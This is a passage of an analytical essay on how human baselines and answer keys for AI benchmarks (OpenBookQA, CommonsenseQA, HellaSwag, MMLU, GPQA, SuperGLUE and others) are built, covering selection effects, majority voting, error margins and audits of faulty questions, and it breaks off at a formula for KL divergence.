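For Mihaylov and colleagues, human accuracy on OpenBookQA is the average of p_q, the probability that a random worker answers question q correctly. Nobody knows the individual probabilities, so they estimated the average from the votes that had decided which questions stayed in the set, where a question needed at least four right answers out of five. With five votes on each of the 500 test questions, they had 2,500 answers. To allow for chance, they applied Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. If n answers are independent, the probability that their average is more than t too high is at most

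exp(−2nt²).

For n = 2,500 and t = 0.03, this is exp(−4.5), or about 1.1%. Mihaylov and colleagues therefore subtracted 3 points from the workers' observed average and presented the result as a cautious estimate. The estimates were 91.7% for the test questions and 89.3% for the development questions, so the observed averages must have been 94.7% and 92.3%.

The subtraction deals with sampling error, but the votes have another problem. A question could survive because people find it easy or because five workers happened to do well on it. Suppose every question had the same true accuracy p. A share p⁵ of the questions would get five right answers, and a share 5p⁴(1 − p) would get four. Among the questions that survive, the share of right answers would be

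[p⁵ + 0.8 × 5p⁴(1 − p)] / [p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)] = (4 − 3p) / (5 − 4p).

If the true accuracy were 80%, the surviving votes would be 88.9% accurate, which matches CommonsenseQA's baseline only by coincidence. If the true accuracy were 90%, the surviving votes would be 92.9% accurate. Even people guessing at random among four options would appear to score 81%.

Hoeffding's inequality cannot correct this selection effect, because it holds only if the answers fairly represent how workers would respond to the questions. Using a million questions would nearly eliminate the sampling error without reducing the selection effect. Subtracting 3 points happens to cancel the effect almost exactly if true accuracy is 90%, but would leave the estimate almost 6 points too high if it is 80%.

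Mihaylov and colleagues defended reusing the votes by arguing that if the questions in the set were hard for people, it would be unlikely for all of them to have passed the check. This proves little by itself, because the set consists of exactly the questions that passed. The share that passed, 73%, is more informative, but it fits two very different situations. If every question had a true accuracy of 80%, about 74% would pass. The same share would pass if most of the questions were very easy and the rest were bad, in which case the check would have removed mainly the bad ones.

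Mihaylov and colleagues took 100 random questions from each of the finished training, development and test sets and collected five new answers to each question. The scores were 88.6% on the training questions, 90.2% on the development questions and 91.6% on the test questions. If every question had a true accuracy of 80%, the new scores would have fallen to around 80%. The check must therefore have removed many questions that really were harder or faulty. The published 91.7% is about right, but the new answers are much better evidence for it than the original calculation.

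Each new score still has a margin of error. It is based on 500 answers, but five answers to one question provide less information than answers to five different questions. For the test questions, the margin is 2.4 points if the answers are independent and 5.4 points if all five workers on a question are always right or wrong together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 97.2% is 5.6 points above the new human score, so it very probably beat the average worker.

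### What a majority vote does

CommonsenseQA's baseline is the score of a five-person majority rather than of a typical worker. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, the probability that at least three are right is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.328 + 0.410 + 0.205 = 0.942.

With three people instead of five, the majority would be right 90% of the time.

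By the same arithmetic, CommonsenseQA's majority score of 88.9% would require individual workers to be right only about 74% of the time if their errors were independent. In OpenBookQA's new test answers, individual workers were right 91.6% of the time, and majority votes of five such workers would score 99.5% if their errors were independent. OpenBookQA's human baseline is about 3 points higher than CommonsenseQA's, but the gap in individual accuracy may be much wider.

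In practice, people's errors are not independent, and shared errors reduce the accuracy gained by majority voting. Suppose 10% of the questions mislead everyone, perhaps because the wording is confusing or the key is wrong. On the others, each person is right 89% of the time, so their overall accuracy is still 80%. A majority vote of five people would score 89%, compared with 94% if their errors were independent. If all the errors were shared, voting would not help. CommonsenseQA's typical worker could therefore be anywhere from about 74% to 89% accurate, and only the workers' individual answers would show where in that range.

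People tend to miss the same questions, as *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) shows. The paper measured human accuracy on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks that preceded SuperGLUE, by having five workers answer each of up to 500 questions per task. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the majority vote matched the key 91.2% of the time. If errors were independent, that figure would imply that individual workers were right about 77% of the time and that roughly 3 in 1,000 unanimous answers were wrong. The key actually disagreed with 49 in 1,000 unanimous answers. The votes alone can't show whether the workers shared a misunderstanding or the key was wrong.

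Counting only the questions on which all five workers agreed also widened the gap between people and BERT, from 6.6 points to 10.2. Across the nine tasks, the human average rose from 87.1 to 93.7, while BERT's rose from 80.5 to 83.5. Keeping only unanimous questions removes those that people find unclear, but it also removes some that are clear and difficult. The resulting human baseline is therefore more useful for finding where a model fails on easy material than for estimating what people can do.

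### HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA and ARC

For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues had five workers answer 200 questions based on video captions and 200 based on how-to articles. The majority scored 94.0% on the captions and 96.5% on the articles. To get a figure for the whole test, they weighted the two scores by the number of test questions of each kind:

0.35 × 94.0 + 0.65 × 96.5 = 95.6.

The margin of error is about 2 points, so GPT-4's 95.3% is indistinguishable from the baseline.

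Zellers and colleagues also give separate scores for familiar topics, which appear in the training questions, and unfamiliar ones, which don't. BERT scores 49.7% on familiar topics and 45.0% on unfamiliar ones, while people score 95.6% and 95.7%. The human scores are no evidence of whether people find unfamiliar topics harder, because under the weighting formula, the human score for a group of questions depends only on its mix of captions and articles. It would barely change even if people did find them harder. They may well not, since people know about shaving and sharpening knives whether or not these topics are in the training questions.

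Question selection also raises HellaSwag's human baseline. Zellers and colleagues kept the questions with the most agreement, partly because workers found the real endings of some video captions implausible. Choosing a different ending counts as an error, so this step removed questions that people would have got wrong.

WinoGrande's human score of 94.0% is a majority vote of three workers. The votes must be new, because if Sakaguchi and colleagues had reused the votes that selected the questions, the score would have been 100%. A second group of three therefore disagreed with the answer key on 6% of the questions that a first group had confirmed. Some of this disagreement must come from carelessness or real uncertainty, since it would not occur if people always made the same mistakes. A larger group might overcome it. If the vote covered all 1,767 test questions, the margin of error is about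 1 point.

Bisk and colleagues measured human accuracy on PIQA's development questions at 94.9%. The people whose votes produced this figure had passed a qualifying task, so they were selected for being good at this kind of question. When Bisk and colleagues examined the errors, they found that some answers counted as mistakes "are actually correct but required a websearch to verify". Looking things up would presumably raise the human score.

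The two solutions to a PIQA question often differ by a single word, and the human workers had a button that highlighted the difference. Bisk and colleagues say the button made workers much faster and more accurate. Giving workers this help, which the models lacked, was probably fair, because PIQA tests physical common sense and overlooking a changed word is a failure of attention. But without the button, the human baseline would have been lower and models would have reached it sooner.

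ARC has no measured human accuracy. GPT-4's 96.3% on the Challenge Set may be higher than most pupils aged 8 to 13 would score, but Clark and colleagues report no human score to compare it with.

| Set | Human baseline | Questions | Way of combining answers | 95% margin | Typical worker, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 88.9% | 100 | majority of 5 | 6.2 points | about 74% |
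| OpenBookQA, published | 91.7% | 500 | average of 5, less 3 points | see text | – |
| OpenBookQA, new answers | 91.6% | 100 | average of 5 | 2.4 to 5.4 points | 91.6% (measured) |
| HellaSwag | 95.6% | 400 | majority of 5, weighted | 2.0 points | about 82% |
| WinoGrande | 94.0% | probably 1,767 | majority of 3 | about 1 point | about 85% |
| PIQA | 94.9% | development questions | majority | – | – |
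| ARC | none | – | – | – | – |

The last column gives a lower limit rather than an estimate, because shared errors would bring the typical worker's score closer to the majority's. But a model that scores 90% on HellaSwag, below the human baseline, might still be better than most of the workers whose answers produced that baseline. Similarly, on SWAG, BERT scored just below the human baseline but, as Nangia and Bowman point out, above individual expert annotators.

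The effect of the method is easiest to see where several teams have tested people on similar questions. The Winograd Schema Challenge, from which WinoGrande takes its format, has 273 questions written by experts. One asks what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large." An early study with paid online workers, described by Nangia and Bowman, found an average accuracy of 92.1%, while Sakaguchi and colleagues got 96.5% on the same set. The human score is 95.9% for the GLUE version, based on the majority vote of five people, and 100% for the SuperGLUE version. A model that scored 94% would be above the first of these four figures and below the rest. Some of the variation may come from the questions themselves, because those in GLUE and SuperGLUE are not identical to the originals.

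### MMLU and GPQA

MMLU is a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) reports that workers on Mechanical Turk scored 34.5%, less than 10 points better than guessing. It also estimates expert accuracy at 89.8%, which people often cite as the human baseline.

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, estimates expert accuracy at 89.8%, averaged over all subjects. For questions taken from real exams, it uses the 95th-percentile score of human test-takers, which is about 87% for the US medical licensing exam. Where exam results weren't available, it uses what it calls an educated guess. Nobody scored 89.8% on the whole test, and the figure represents the combined accuracy of top specialists, each answering questions in their own field. The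 best models now score above 90%, but 89.8% was never a ceiling on human accuracy, since one in twenty people who sat the exams scored higher than the results used in the estimate.

Experts have been tested on GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who hold or are studying for a doctorate in the relevant field score 65%, or 74% after discounting errors that came to light afterwards. Skilled people from other fields score only 34%, despite spending over 30 minutes on average with full access to the web.

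Most developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 of these questions. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a page that describes the tests the firm runs, gives 65% and 34% as the human scores for Diamond, but those are the scores for the full set. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes Diamond as the questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. By that rule, the experts who checked the questions would score 100% on Diamond and the non-experts less than 50%, whatever their real abilities. This is a more extreme case of OpenBookQA's selection effect, and it raises the experts' score while lowering the non-experts'.

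labindex, a website with no named author, gives expert accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. This doesn't fit the rule just described, so either the rule was looser in practice or the 81.3% comes from other answers. It is nevertheless a more suitable comparison than 65%, since it at least refers to the same questions that the models answer.

Recent models score above all three human figures. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. In June 2026, labindex lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 94.1% and GPT-5.5 at 93.5%. The highest score on Mercor's *GPQA Diamond*, a company leaderboard, is 94.2%, which is 13 points above the highest human figure, excluding the 100% that the selection rule would produce.

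It would be strange to call any of these expert scores a ceiling. A GPQA question has an answer that its writer can defend from the science, and the human score measures how often other specialists find it. When a model beats experts on GPQA, the natural explanation is better knowledge or reasoning on these questions, although its training data might also have included some of them. For a common-sense question, people's agreement is most of the evidence that the answer key is right, so when a model beats a majority vote on CommonsenseQA, it is harder to say what knowledge the voters could have lacked.

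### SuperGLUE and SQuAD

Declerck and colleagues examined how the human baselines for SuperGLUE and SQuAD were made. SuperGLUE has ten language tasks, and SQuAD tests reading comprehension by asking for the words in a passage that answer a question. By 2023 the best systems had outscored people on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks and on both versions of SQuAD.

In almost every SuperGLUE task, people answered only a small part of the test, while the systems answered all of it. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the total. The conditions also varied from one task to the next:

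| Task | What it asks | People | Best system | Questions people answered | Way of combining answers | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 80.0 | 77.7 | 300 of 1,400 | average | not stated |
| MultiRC | which answers a passage supports | 81.8 | 89.6 | all 166 | majority of 4 | not stated |
| ReCoRD | which name fills a gap in a news text | 91.7 | 96.4 | not stated | not stated | $3.60 |
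| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | 93.6 | 96.0 | 500 of 3,000 | majority of 5 | $17 |
| BoolQ | yes/no questions about a passage | 89.0 | 92.4 | 100 | majority of 5 | $23.75 |
| COPA | the likelier cause or effect of an event | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100 | majority of 5 | $23.75 |

Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain part of the systems' lead over people on ReCoRD. That is plausible, because people paid $3.60 an hour have good reason to hurry. But the systems also outscored people on RTE and BoolQ, where the pay was much better, and the tasks differ too much to isolate the effect of pay by comparing them. Isolating it would require an experiment in which people answered the same questions for different wages.

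Workers were also screened differently across tasks. For RTE, they practised on 20 questions and had to get at least 65% right. For BoolQ, COPA and four other tasks, they practised on 30 and had to score at or above the median for all workers. This cutoff removes up to half of the candidates, so the baseline describes better-than-average workers. On WiC, where voting did not raise the human score, people still beat the best system.

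No system can beat COPA's human score of 100%. The majority answer was right on all 100 questions, which would happen quite often even if its true accuracy were 98% or 99%. The best system, at 99.4%, may therefore already be better than people, but 100 questions are too few to tell.

SQuAD's first version measured human accuracy in an unusual way. At least three workers marked the answer to each question in the passage, then one worker's answer counted as the human prediction and the others served as the key. Two people who both understand a passage can choose slightly different words from it, and this method would count some of those choices as errors. Declerck and colleagues think that it probably underestimates people. The workers were also advised to answer five questions in two minutes, for $9 an hour. The second version used a majority vote, allowed a minute per question and paid $10.50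 an hour. The best system's lead over people was 8.3 points on the first version and 4.1 on the second, but the better method may not be the only reason for the smaller lead, because the second version also added questions with no answer.

People and systems also get very different amounts of practice. In one GLUE task, QQP, the test-taker decides whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. Nangia and Bowman gave their workers short instructions and 20 examples, while BERT trained on 364,000. BERT scored 89.3% and the workers 80.4%. Nangia and Bowman had trouble writing instructions that matched the answer key, and they suspect BERT had learned what the labels meant in this dataset. When they trained BERT on only 1,000 examples, its score fell to 77.8%, below the workers' score.

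It is hard to say which of these comparisons is fair. A thousand examples is still fifty times what the workers had, but the workers also had a lifetime of experience reading English. The version with 364,000 examples is the relevant one for someone who wants a program to sort Quora questions, and it does that better than untrained people. But its lead is weak evidence that it understands sentences as well as people do, because much of that lead came from learning a local convention. A fair comparison is easier in one respect with today's prompted models, since they can receive the same instructions and the same few examples as people.

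The choice of people mattered on GLUE as well. CoLA is the GLUE task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Its score is the correlation between the answers given and the answer key, with 100 for perfect agreement. Nangia and Bowman's workers scored 66.4, while doctoral students in linguistics had scored 71.3 in an earlier test. The best system at the time scored 65.4, about 1 point below the workers and 6 below the students.

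Declerck and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support claims of superhuman performance. They add that it does not show the opposite either, because nobody had tested people under the right conditions. They mostly criticize flaws that would lower the human score, but the baselines for common-sense questions also have flaws that raise it. Small samples can push the score either way, and inattentive workers lower it. Majority votes, screening, and discarding the questions that people get wrong all raise it.

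### Better baselines

Some of the improvements that Declerck and colleagues propose would take very little effort. They want test makers to report how many people took part, how they were recruited, their backgrounds and their pay, and to describe the training and how answers were combined. They also want each person's individual answers published, which would have resolved several of the uncertainties about CommonsenseQA. With the 500 original answers, anyone could work out the typical worker's score, the best worker's score and the number of tied votes, and see which errors the workers shared.

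Declerck and colleagues make more expensive proposals. They recommend giving the people tested proper training and higher pay, because developers put a great deal of effort into improving their systems. They also suggest asking people to explain their answers, which encourages care and helps identify ambiguous questions.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a more ambitious standard for comparing AI systems with people across ten broad abilities, including memory, reasoning and social understanding. Their baseline would be a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the US. These adults would do the same tasks as the AI systems, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and access to tools. Burnell and colleagues set the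 education requirement because many real tasks need knowledge and skills that people develop fully only as adults, usually with formal schooling.

They would also replace the single human score with the percentage of people a system outperforms. A system above the median on an ability matches at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile matches almost everyone. They considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty of a maximum is difficult to estimate, and the maximum tends to rise with the number of people tested. Reporting a system's place among people would remove the need to choose between an average, a vote and an expert, and the temptation to treat one score as a ceiling.

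On tests like CommonsenseQA, ordinary adults who have passed no qualifying task may well score lower than the committees behind the present baselines, so models would overtake the typical person before they reach those baselines. Percentiles would also be unstable on tests where everyone does well. If the middle half of adults scored between 94% and 96% on HellaSwag, a model that improved from 94% to 96% would move from the 25th to the 75th percentile. On a sample of 100 questions, that two-point difference is well within the margin of error for a single person's score.

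A representative sample of adults would not be the right comparison for every test. Most adults would score close to chance on GPQA, so knowing that a model beats 99% of them would not help anyone decide whether to trust it with chemistry. Burnell and colleagues intend their baseline for general abilities, where a representative sample makes more sense. They doubt that existing tests are good enough for this purpose, partly because many are public and models may have seen the questions. They are working with academic researchers on new tests whose questions will stay private.

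## Errors and disagreements in the answer keys

The human baselines for these tests count every mismatch with the answer key as a human error, but sometimes the key is wrong. BoolQ, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, includes a passage that calls shower gel a "perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo". The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the key says yes, so anyone who understands the passage and answers no is marked wrong. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi and colleagues list this question among the faulty ones they found in popular tests.

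Other questions have more than one defensible answer. One in CommonsenseQA asks what you might do plenty of when you watch a film with friends. The options are "see what happens", "enjoy stories", "pass time", "have fun" and "interesting". Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, consider "enjoy stories", "pass time" and "have fun" all acceptable. HellaSwag has similar cases. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, reproduce a question about removing roof shingles, in which a man is sitting on a roof. In one ending he "is ripping level tiles off", and in another he "starts pulling up roofing on a roof".

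Some questions have no good answer. Another CommonsenseQA question asks what a person would need to do if their captain died at sea, and the options are "cross street", "have a party", "experience life", "cross road" and "man crew". Palta and colleagues judge that none of them fits. Most people would probably still pick "man crew", since it is the only option related to ships, so a sensible respondent can still be marked correct on a question like this.

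### The answer-key ceiling

Suppose that 4% of a test's keys are wrong and that another 8% of its questions have two equally good answers, only one of which counts as correct. A perfect respondent, who always chooses a best answer, gets the other 88% of the questions right and loses the 4% with wrong keys. On the 8% with two good answers, nothing in the question reveals which one is in the key, so the respondent gets half of them on average. The expected score is

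0.88 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.92.

If a share w of the keys is wrong and a share t of the questions has two equally good answers, the answer-key ceiling is 1 − w − t/2.

A perfect respondent can score slightly above 92% by luck. On a test of 1,000 questions, 80 would have two good answers, and the number of these on which the respondent matches the key has a standard deviation of √(80 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 4.5. The respondent would therefore score between 91.1% and 92.9% about 95% of the time. A model that scores 94% is probably predicting which answer the test writers chose, not just choosing a good one. A model that scores above 96% must be giving some wrong answers that the key marks as correct.

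A fine-tuned model can learn question writers' habits when the same people wrote the training and test questions. CommonsenseQA's ten main writers, for example, wrote questions in both sets. If one of them tended to prefer answers like "have fun" to answers like "pass time", the model could learn that preference. Tedeschi and colleagues point out that people cannot exploit such links between training and test questions.

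*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) measures this effect on a different task, sorting scanned documents by type. After an audit corrected the labels of 1,166 test pages, a model trained on the original labels still gave the original label for 75.8% of those pages and the corrected one for only 15.7%. A simpler model that relied on word counts repeated 56.8% of the errors. Only the two models with the highest scores on the original labels lost accuracy when the labels were corrected. Models can learn only errors that follow a pattern, though, so the training questions would not help a model predict that someone had typed B instead of C by accident.

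Prompted models usually haven't been deliberately trained on a test's questions. If one reliably scores above the ceiling, either the questions were in its training data anyway or the ceiling estimate is too low.

### The HellaSwag audit

Chizhov and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for faults in all 10,042 of HellaSwag's validation questions, which researchers commonly use as the test. They gave Gemini the ending marked correct so that it would assess each question rather than answer it.

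| Fault | All questions | Video captions | How-to articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar error or typo in the question | 30.9% | 46.1% | 23.6% |
| Grammar error or typo in the correct ending | 24.1% | 17.3% | 27.3% |
| Grammar error or typo in a wrong ending | 68.6% | 54.6% | 75.2% |
| Incoherent question | 4.0% | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| Incoherent correct ending | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Correct ending illogical in context | 3.2% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
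| Nonsensical wrong ending | 85.1% | 67.8% | 93.3% |
| Ethical concerns | 4.7% | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| A different ending is best | 1.1% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Several endings fit equally well | 8.0% | 11.7% | 6.2% |

The highest figure, 85.1%, is for wrong endings that make no sense in any context. One example is a recommendation for car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". But how common such endings are is uncertain. Two people checked 100 of the questions and agreed with each other about this fault only 40% of the time. Gemini agreed with one of them 79% of the time and with the other 47%. Agreement on grammar errors was much higher, at 73% to 86%.

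The evidence for the last row is weaker still, because the endings that Gemini considered equally good barely overlapped with those that either person chose. Chizhov and colleagues left this category out of their further analysis. This makes HellaSwag's answer-key ceiling hard to estimate. If the last two rows were right, the ceiling would be 100% − 1.1% − 4.0%, or 94.9%, which is below both the human baseline of 95.6% and GPT-4's 95.3%. If only the 1.1% were right, it would be 98.9%. The human baseline is some evidence that the ceiling is above 94.9%, because people who have not studied the key can't reliably score higher than the ceiling.

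Most of the faults make a question easier or harder without making its answer key wrong. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, scored 62% overall, but 54% on questions that were incoherent and 38% on questions whose correct ending was incoherent. It scored 65% on questions where a wrong ending contained a grammar error, which implies a score of about 55% on questions without such an error.

Length matters too. Chizhov and colleagues scored each ending by the average log-probability of its tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes:

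L = (1/|S|) Σ log P(y_t | x_<t),

where S is the sequence of tokens, y_t is the token at position t, and x_<t is everything before it. Later tokens are easier to predict because more text precedes them, so longer endings tend to get higher averages. Llama was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest and 59% of the time when it wasn't.

Chizhov and colleagues then hid the question from ten models, either removing it or replacing it with meaningless filler text ("Lorem ipsum"). On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same when the question was removed. For 18% of the items, all ten models chose the right ending without the question, and for 75%, at least one did. The results with filler text were broadly similar.

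Memorization might explain some of this, but Chizhov and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause. Many of the unchanged choices were wrong, and a model that had memorized the key would probably not repeat wrong answers. Choices were also no more likely to stay the same on questions that closely resembled one in HellaSwag's training set.

Their conclusion that the question plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases is too strong. When Qwen 2.5 32B saw all four endings together, it scored 92% with the question and 70% without it. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, it would be right both times on 64% of the questions (0.92 × 0.70). It was right both times on 67%, so most of the agreement follows from the two scores being high. The drop in score is more informative, and it was larger for OLMo 2 32B, which fell from 86% to 50%. Both models made considerable use of the question, although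 without it they still scored far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Chizhov and colleagues packaged their checks as a free tool, BenCheck, and applied it to three other sets, using Google's Gemma 3 12B as the test model. One of these sets was the English part of Global PIQA, a newer, multilingual counterpart of PIQA.

| Set | Chance | Full question | Question removed | Filler text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
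| HellaSwag | 25% | 79.2% | 64.6% | 52.3% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 58.9% | 49.8% | 49.0% |
| PIQA | 50% | 86.4% | 77.1% | 71.4% |
| Global PIQA | 50% | 84.6% | 79.7% | 70.0% |

WinoGrande is the only set on which Gemma did no better than guessing when the question was hidden. Its options are single words, which offer few clues without the question. Gemma's score on PIQA stayed high, even though PIQA's makers had used AFLite to remove predictable questions. Bad grammar in the wrong options probably isn't the main clue, because Global PIQA has less than half as much of it, yet Gemma did about as well there without the question.

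Chizhov and colleagues concede that HellaSwag may still help rank models when combined with other tests. The intended ending is the best one in the great majority of questions, and models that score above chance tend to be more capable. But they object to treating the score as a measure of common sense specifically. Deleting the faulty questions would not solve the problem, because it would remove most of the questions based on video captions and leave mainly those based on how-to articles.

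### Asking people again

Palta and colleagues tested the answer keys of CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, a set of three-option questions about social situations. They took 125 questions from each and had people rate how plausible each option was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each option without seeing the other options, and nobody rated two options of the same question. This produced 5,000 ratings.

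In each set, the option with the highest average rating differed from the key on 28 of the 125 questions, or 22.4%. One of these questions describes Ash, who makes up for failing a test by retaking it, and asks how Ash will feel. The average ratings were 4.8 for "proud", 4.2 for "relieved" and 3.6 for "accomplished", but "proud" is not the answer in the key. When Palta and colleagues inspected the 56 questions from both sets where the ratings and the key differed, they found many that were ambiguous or had options that didn't fit the question. Most questions in a comparison group had no prominent fault.

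The 22.4% is not an error rate, because with only five ratings per option, chance alone can put one of two equally plausible options half a point ahead. Palta and colleagues also had five to ten people choose the best answer from the full list. Even on the questions where the ratings contradicted the key, the majority's choice matched the key about 70% of the time. Across all questions, the majority matched the key 87.4% of the time for CommonsenseQA and 89.1% for Social IQa.

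The figure for CommonsenseQA is close to the 88.9% that Talmor and colleagues measured with different people and questions. If the majority were always right, 12.6% of the keys would be wrong and the answer-key ceiling would be 87.4%, two points below KEAR's score, whereas the ceiling would be 100% if the key were always right. The true ceiling presumably lies in between, but there is no reference source for checking answers to questions such as whether friends watching a film are having fun or passing time.

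Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, found much lower agreement. They took 30 questions from each of nine tests of social, moral and everyday reasoning, and 117 people gave 2,685 responses by moving sliders from 0 to 100. For questions with several options, the researchers counted the highest-rated option as the person's answer. People's answers matched the keys 69.7% of the time on average, ranging from 45% for judging whether a comment is supportive to 88% for simple ethical questions. On Social IQa, agreement was 68%.

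This is 21 points below Palta and colleagues' result for Social IQa, but they counted majority votes, while Ying and colleagues counted individual answers. If errors were independent, a majority of five such people would be right 81% of the time, so voting could account for more than half of the gap. Ying and colleagues also chose these tests because they cover subjective topics, so the 69.7% is weak evidence about questions on rivers and spoons.

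Some of the disagreements with the answer key are hard to blame on careless respondents. People rated the comment "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average, but the key labels it unsupportive. In a Social IQa question, Jan searches the house because she is scared that there might be a robber. The possible reasons are "be safe", "was afraid of criminals" and "secure". Most people rated all three as highly likely, but the key marks only the second as correct.

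The choice of annotators can also change a score. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, collected new labels for two other sets. Six researchers and doctoral students labelled one, and 244 online workers judged 2,000 short sentences from the other, such as "He drinks apple", as plausible or implausible. Some people call sentences plausible more readily than others, so Kejriwal and colleagues measured, among other things, how much the annotators' average answers differed. Such variation changed estimates of human performance by almost 10 percent in some cases and estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4 percent.

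### Scores without the faulty questions

GPT-4 scored 84.3% on the CommonsenseQA questions that Palta and colleagues used, three points below the human majority. On the questions where the ratings supported the key, GPT-4 scored 92.0% and people scored 92.6%, a difference equivalent to about half a question. Most of GPT-4's deficit therefore came from questions where the ratings did not support the key. On Social IQa, GPT-4 still trailed people by 4.5 points on the questions with supported keys.

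In the most thorough of these re-annotations, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, tracing them to their original sources where possible. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions are faulty. If all of these had wrong keys, the answer-key ceiling would be 93.5%, but many are unclear rather than wrongly keyed, so the ceiling is probably higher.

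The faults are concentrated in a few subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and about a third of the answer keys were wrong, so a perfect respondent would score about 67%. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on all 100 questions, but between 86% and 93% on the sound ones. Someone who saw only the original results might have concluded that language models knew little about viruses.

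Gema and colleagues emphasize that removing faulty questions changes the ranking of models. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose to joint first with 93%, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 91%. But only 43 sound questions remained, so the two models differ by one question. The evidence for the new ranking is much weaker than the evidence for the overall rise in scores.

They also found that in professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. They suggest that the models may have memorized the keys. This is plausible for formal logic, where many keys are wrong. It is less convincing for law, where a common fault is that the question doesn't say it concerns US law. A model that assumes US law would match the key without having seen it.

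As models improve, faulty questions account for a larger share of their apparent errors. On a test with 4% wrong keys, a model with a true error rate of 2% will have an apparent error rate of about 6%, and a model with a true rate of 1% will have an apparent rate of about 5%. The second model makes half as many real errors, but the two scores differ by only about one percentage point. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports the results of cleaning a range of popular tests and checking every model error by hand. On most of the tests, most of the errors came from wrong keys or bad questions. Nearly every model still made some genuine mistakes on nearly every cleaned test.

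Checking answer keys by hand is slow, and automatic methods have limits. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) uses the probabilities that models give to each option to look for suspicious questions in ARC, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag and MMLU. On 373 MMLU questions that experts had checked, its signals found between two and four of the nine faulty ones. Another method flags questions on which several models agree on an answer that isn't in the key, but *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) notes that models can share a misunderstanding. A manual check of three suspicious GPQA Diamond questions found independent evidence of a wrong key for only one.

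Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97.2% on OpenBookQA, and GPT-4 scored 96.3% on ARC. Unless the models had seen the answers, the ceilings on these tests are unlikely to be much lower than those scores. Answers to science questions are easier to verify than answers to commonsense questions, because anyone can check a fact such as whether steel conducts heat.

### How widely people share common sense

Correcting wrong keys would not help where people disagree about what is true. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used ratings of 4,407 short statements by 2,046 people in the US. Each person rated 50 statements, saying whether they agreed and whether they thought most other people would. Of the 21 people who saw "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed.

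Nguyen and colleagues calculate how commonsensical a statement is from two numbers. If a share d of people agree with it, the consensus is c = 2 × |d − 0.5|, which is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. The awareness, a, is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's opinion. The score is

m = √(c × a).

For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 86% agreed and 95% expected others to agree, which gives √(0.73 × 0.95), or 0.83.

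Each person's score depends on how often they agree with the majority and how often they correctly predict the majority's view. Of 35 language models scored the same way, 25 fell below the median person. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3% and ranked above 64.5% of people. Several models with scores just above 80% also ranked above the median, so a typical person probably scores around 80%. That would mean ordinary people disagree with the majority, or misjudge it, on roughly one statement in five.

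Nguyen and colleagues also split the people into two random halves and compared the scores each half gave the statements. The correlation was 0.60, which they take as a sign of how much people's judgments vary. But each half had only about 11 or 12 ratings per statement, so some of the mismatch is sampling noise. A standard correction for this, 2r/(1 + r), gives 0.75 for the full sample.

How much people disagree also depends on the statements. Many of these were proverbs, lines from campaign emails or opinions about society. People agreed more about facts than opinions, by 9 points on the 100-point scale, and more about the physical world than the social one. Nearly half of CommonsenseQA's questions are about where things are, so people probably disagree less about them than about this collection. They may disagree more about Social IQa. All the raters lived in the US, so these results can't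 show how much common sense differs between countries.

### Scoring against the spread of answers

Ying and colleagues propose comparing a model's answers with the whole range of human answers instead of a single key. One measure they suggest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p_i × log(p_i / q_i),

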